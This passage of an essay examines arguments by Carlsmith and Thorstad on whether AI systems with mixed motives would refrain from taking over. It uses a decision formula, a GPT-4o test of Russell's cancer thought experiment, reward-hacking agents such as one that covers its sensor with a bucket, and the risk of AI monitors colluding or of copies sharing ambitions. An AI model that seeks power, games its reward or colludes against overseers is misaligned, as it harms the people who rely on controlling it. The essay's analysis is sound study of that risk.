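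For this reason, Carlsmith wrote, nobody requires other people to be trustworthy with unlimited power, and he asked "who among us is worthy of such trust?" The question is a reason not to assume that people would remain moderate if they could take such power, though it isn't evidence that they would abuse it.

A simple formula based on the considerations he listed shows how hard it is to separate motive from opportunity. Let p be the chance that a bid for power succeeds, A the value of the power, I the person's dislike of what she must do to get it, F her dislike of failing and S her satisfaction with her present life. She makes the attempt if

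p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

Suppose two women each have A = 10, F = 20 and S = 5. The first has few scruples, so her I is 3. The second would hate what she had to do, so her I is 12.

| Chance of success | Value of trying for the first woman | Value of trying for the second woman | Who tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −17.3 | −18.2 | Neither |
| 99% | 6.7 | −2.2 | The first |

If we saw the two women only when their chance of success was 10 percent, we would think them equally moderate. Nearly everyone's chance of gaining control over humanity is much lower than that, so their not trying is little evidence of which woman they resemble. Premise 2 requires most people to be like the second woman, or at least to place a low value on the power itself.

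The study of how much money people would want in their ideal lives is some of the best evidence for the premise, because many chose a moderate sum. But the money was imaginary, and the study didn't cover control over others. In Gidseg's experiment, people could change a stranger's real earnings, and more of them consistently used this power to help than to harm. But the sums were small, and no experiment can test what people would do with power over the whole world.

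If an AI could take over easily, the difference between the two women would become crucial. In Carlsmith's extreme case, a dislike of lying or stealing might not stop the AI, because it could probably find a route to power that avoided both. But a dislike of ruling over people would stop it, because every route to power leads to ruling over people.

### Whether AI would have similarly mixed motives

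Part of Thorstad's evidence for premise 3, that AI will have mixed motives like ours, is a test of a thought experiment by Stuart Russell. Russell imagined asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. In his scenario, the system gives every living person tumors within weeks so that it can test millions of possible treatments.

Thorstad asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with this single aim. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumors, it refused, citing the aims of saving lives and avoiding unnecessary harm. He hadn't mentioned those aims, so the model must have learned from training that they were relevant.

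This is good evidence that a language model can understand competing values, but weaker evidence that those values would control its actions. The model gives up nothing by refusing in a conversation, and it might condemn an attack there but still carry it out.

Thorstad also described systems that had no second goal to restrain them. One agent earned rewards for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another learned to chop down trees as quickly as possible where trees were plentiful, and it caused deforestation when researchers moved it elsewhere. He thought such simple systems were a poor guide to advanced AI.

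AI may also face pressure to develop scruples. The commenter who mentioned murder expected that others won't want to cooperate with agents that will do anything to reach their goals. Many people avoid lying even when they are sure they won't get caught, and AI systems that work with people and with each other might come to do the same. But the pressure to seem trustworthy would weaken if an AI became powerful enough not to need partners, which is when its restraint would matter most.

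Even if AI systems have mixed motives, they may still seek a great deal of power. The three subagents that wanted to paint, travel and look after their parents all approved of a better-paid job. An agent's motives limit how much power it seeks only if at least one of them counts against having power, or against what the power would do to others.

### A few ambitious agents

Premise 5, that humanity is safe if most AI systems are moderate, doesn't account for the exceptions. If only one person in a million wanted to rule the world, that would still be about 8,000 people. No one has succeeded, but that may be because other people would have resisted them.

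Carlsmith expected an ambitious AI to face resistance too. He argued that by the time the first superintelligent AI exists, many slightly weaker AI systems will already be at work, and developers could use them to monitor it and improve security. Rival developers' systems would also be advancing quickly. But he thought relying on AI systems to restrain one another would leave people exposed, because the systems might join forces, or each might independently stop working for the people it was supposed to obey.

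A population of AI systems could also vary much less than a population of people. Suppose ten companies each develop a model, and each model has an independent 5 percent chance of wanting total control. The chance that at least one of them wants it is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or about 40 percent, but the other nine would usually be available to help resist it. Now suppose instead that all ten companies use copies of one model, and that the copies always have the same motives. The chance that any of them wants total control is only 5 percent, but if one does, they all do.

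Real systems would probably fall somewhere in between. Carlsmith thought that copies of one model would be very similar in whether they had dangerous motives, and that models from different companies might also be similar if the companies used similar training methods. Copies of an ambitious model might lack the moderate majority that can restrain an ambitious few among people.
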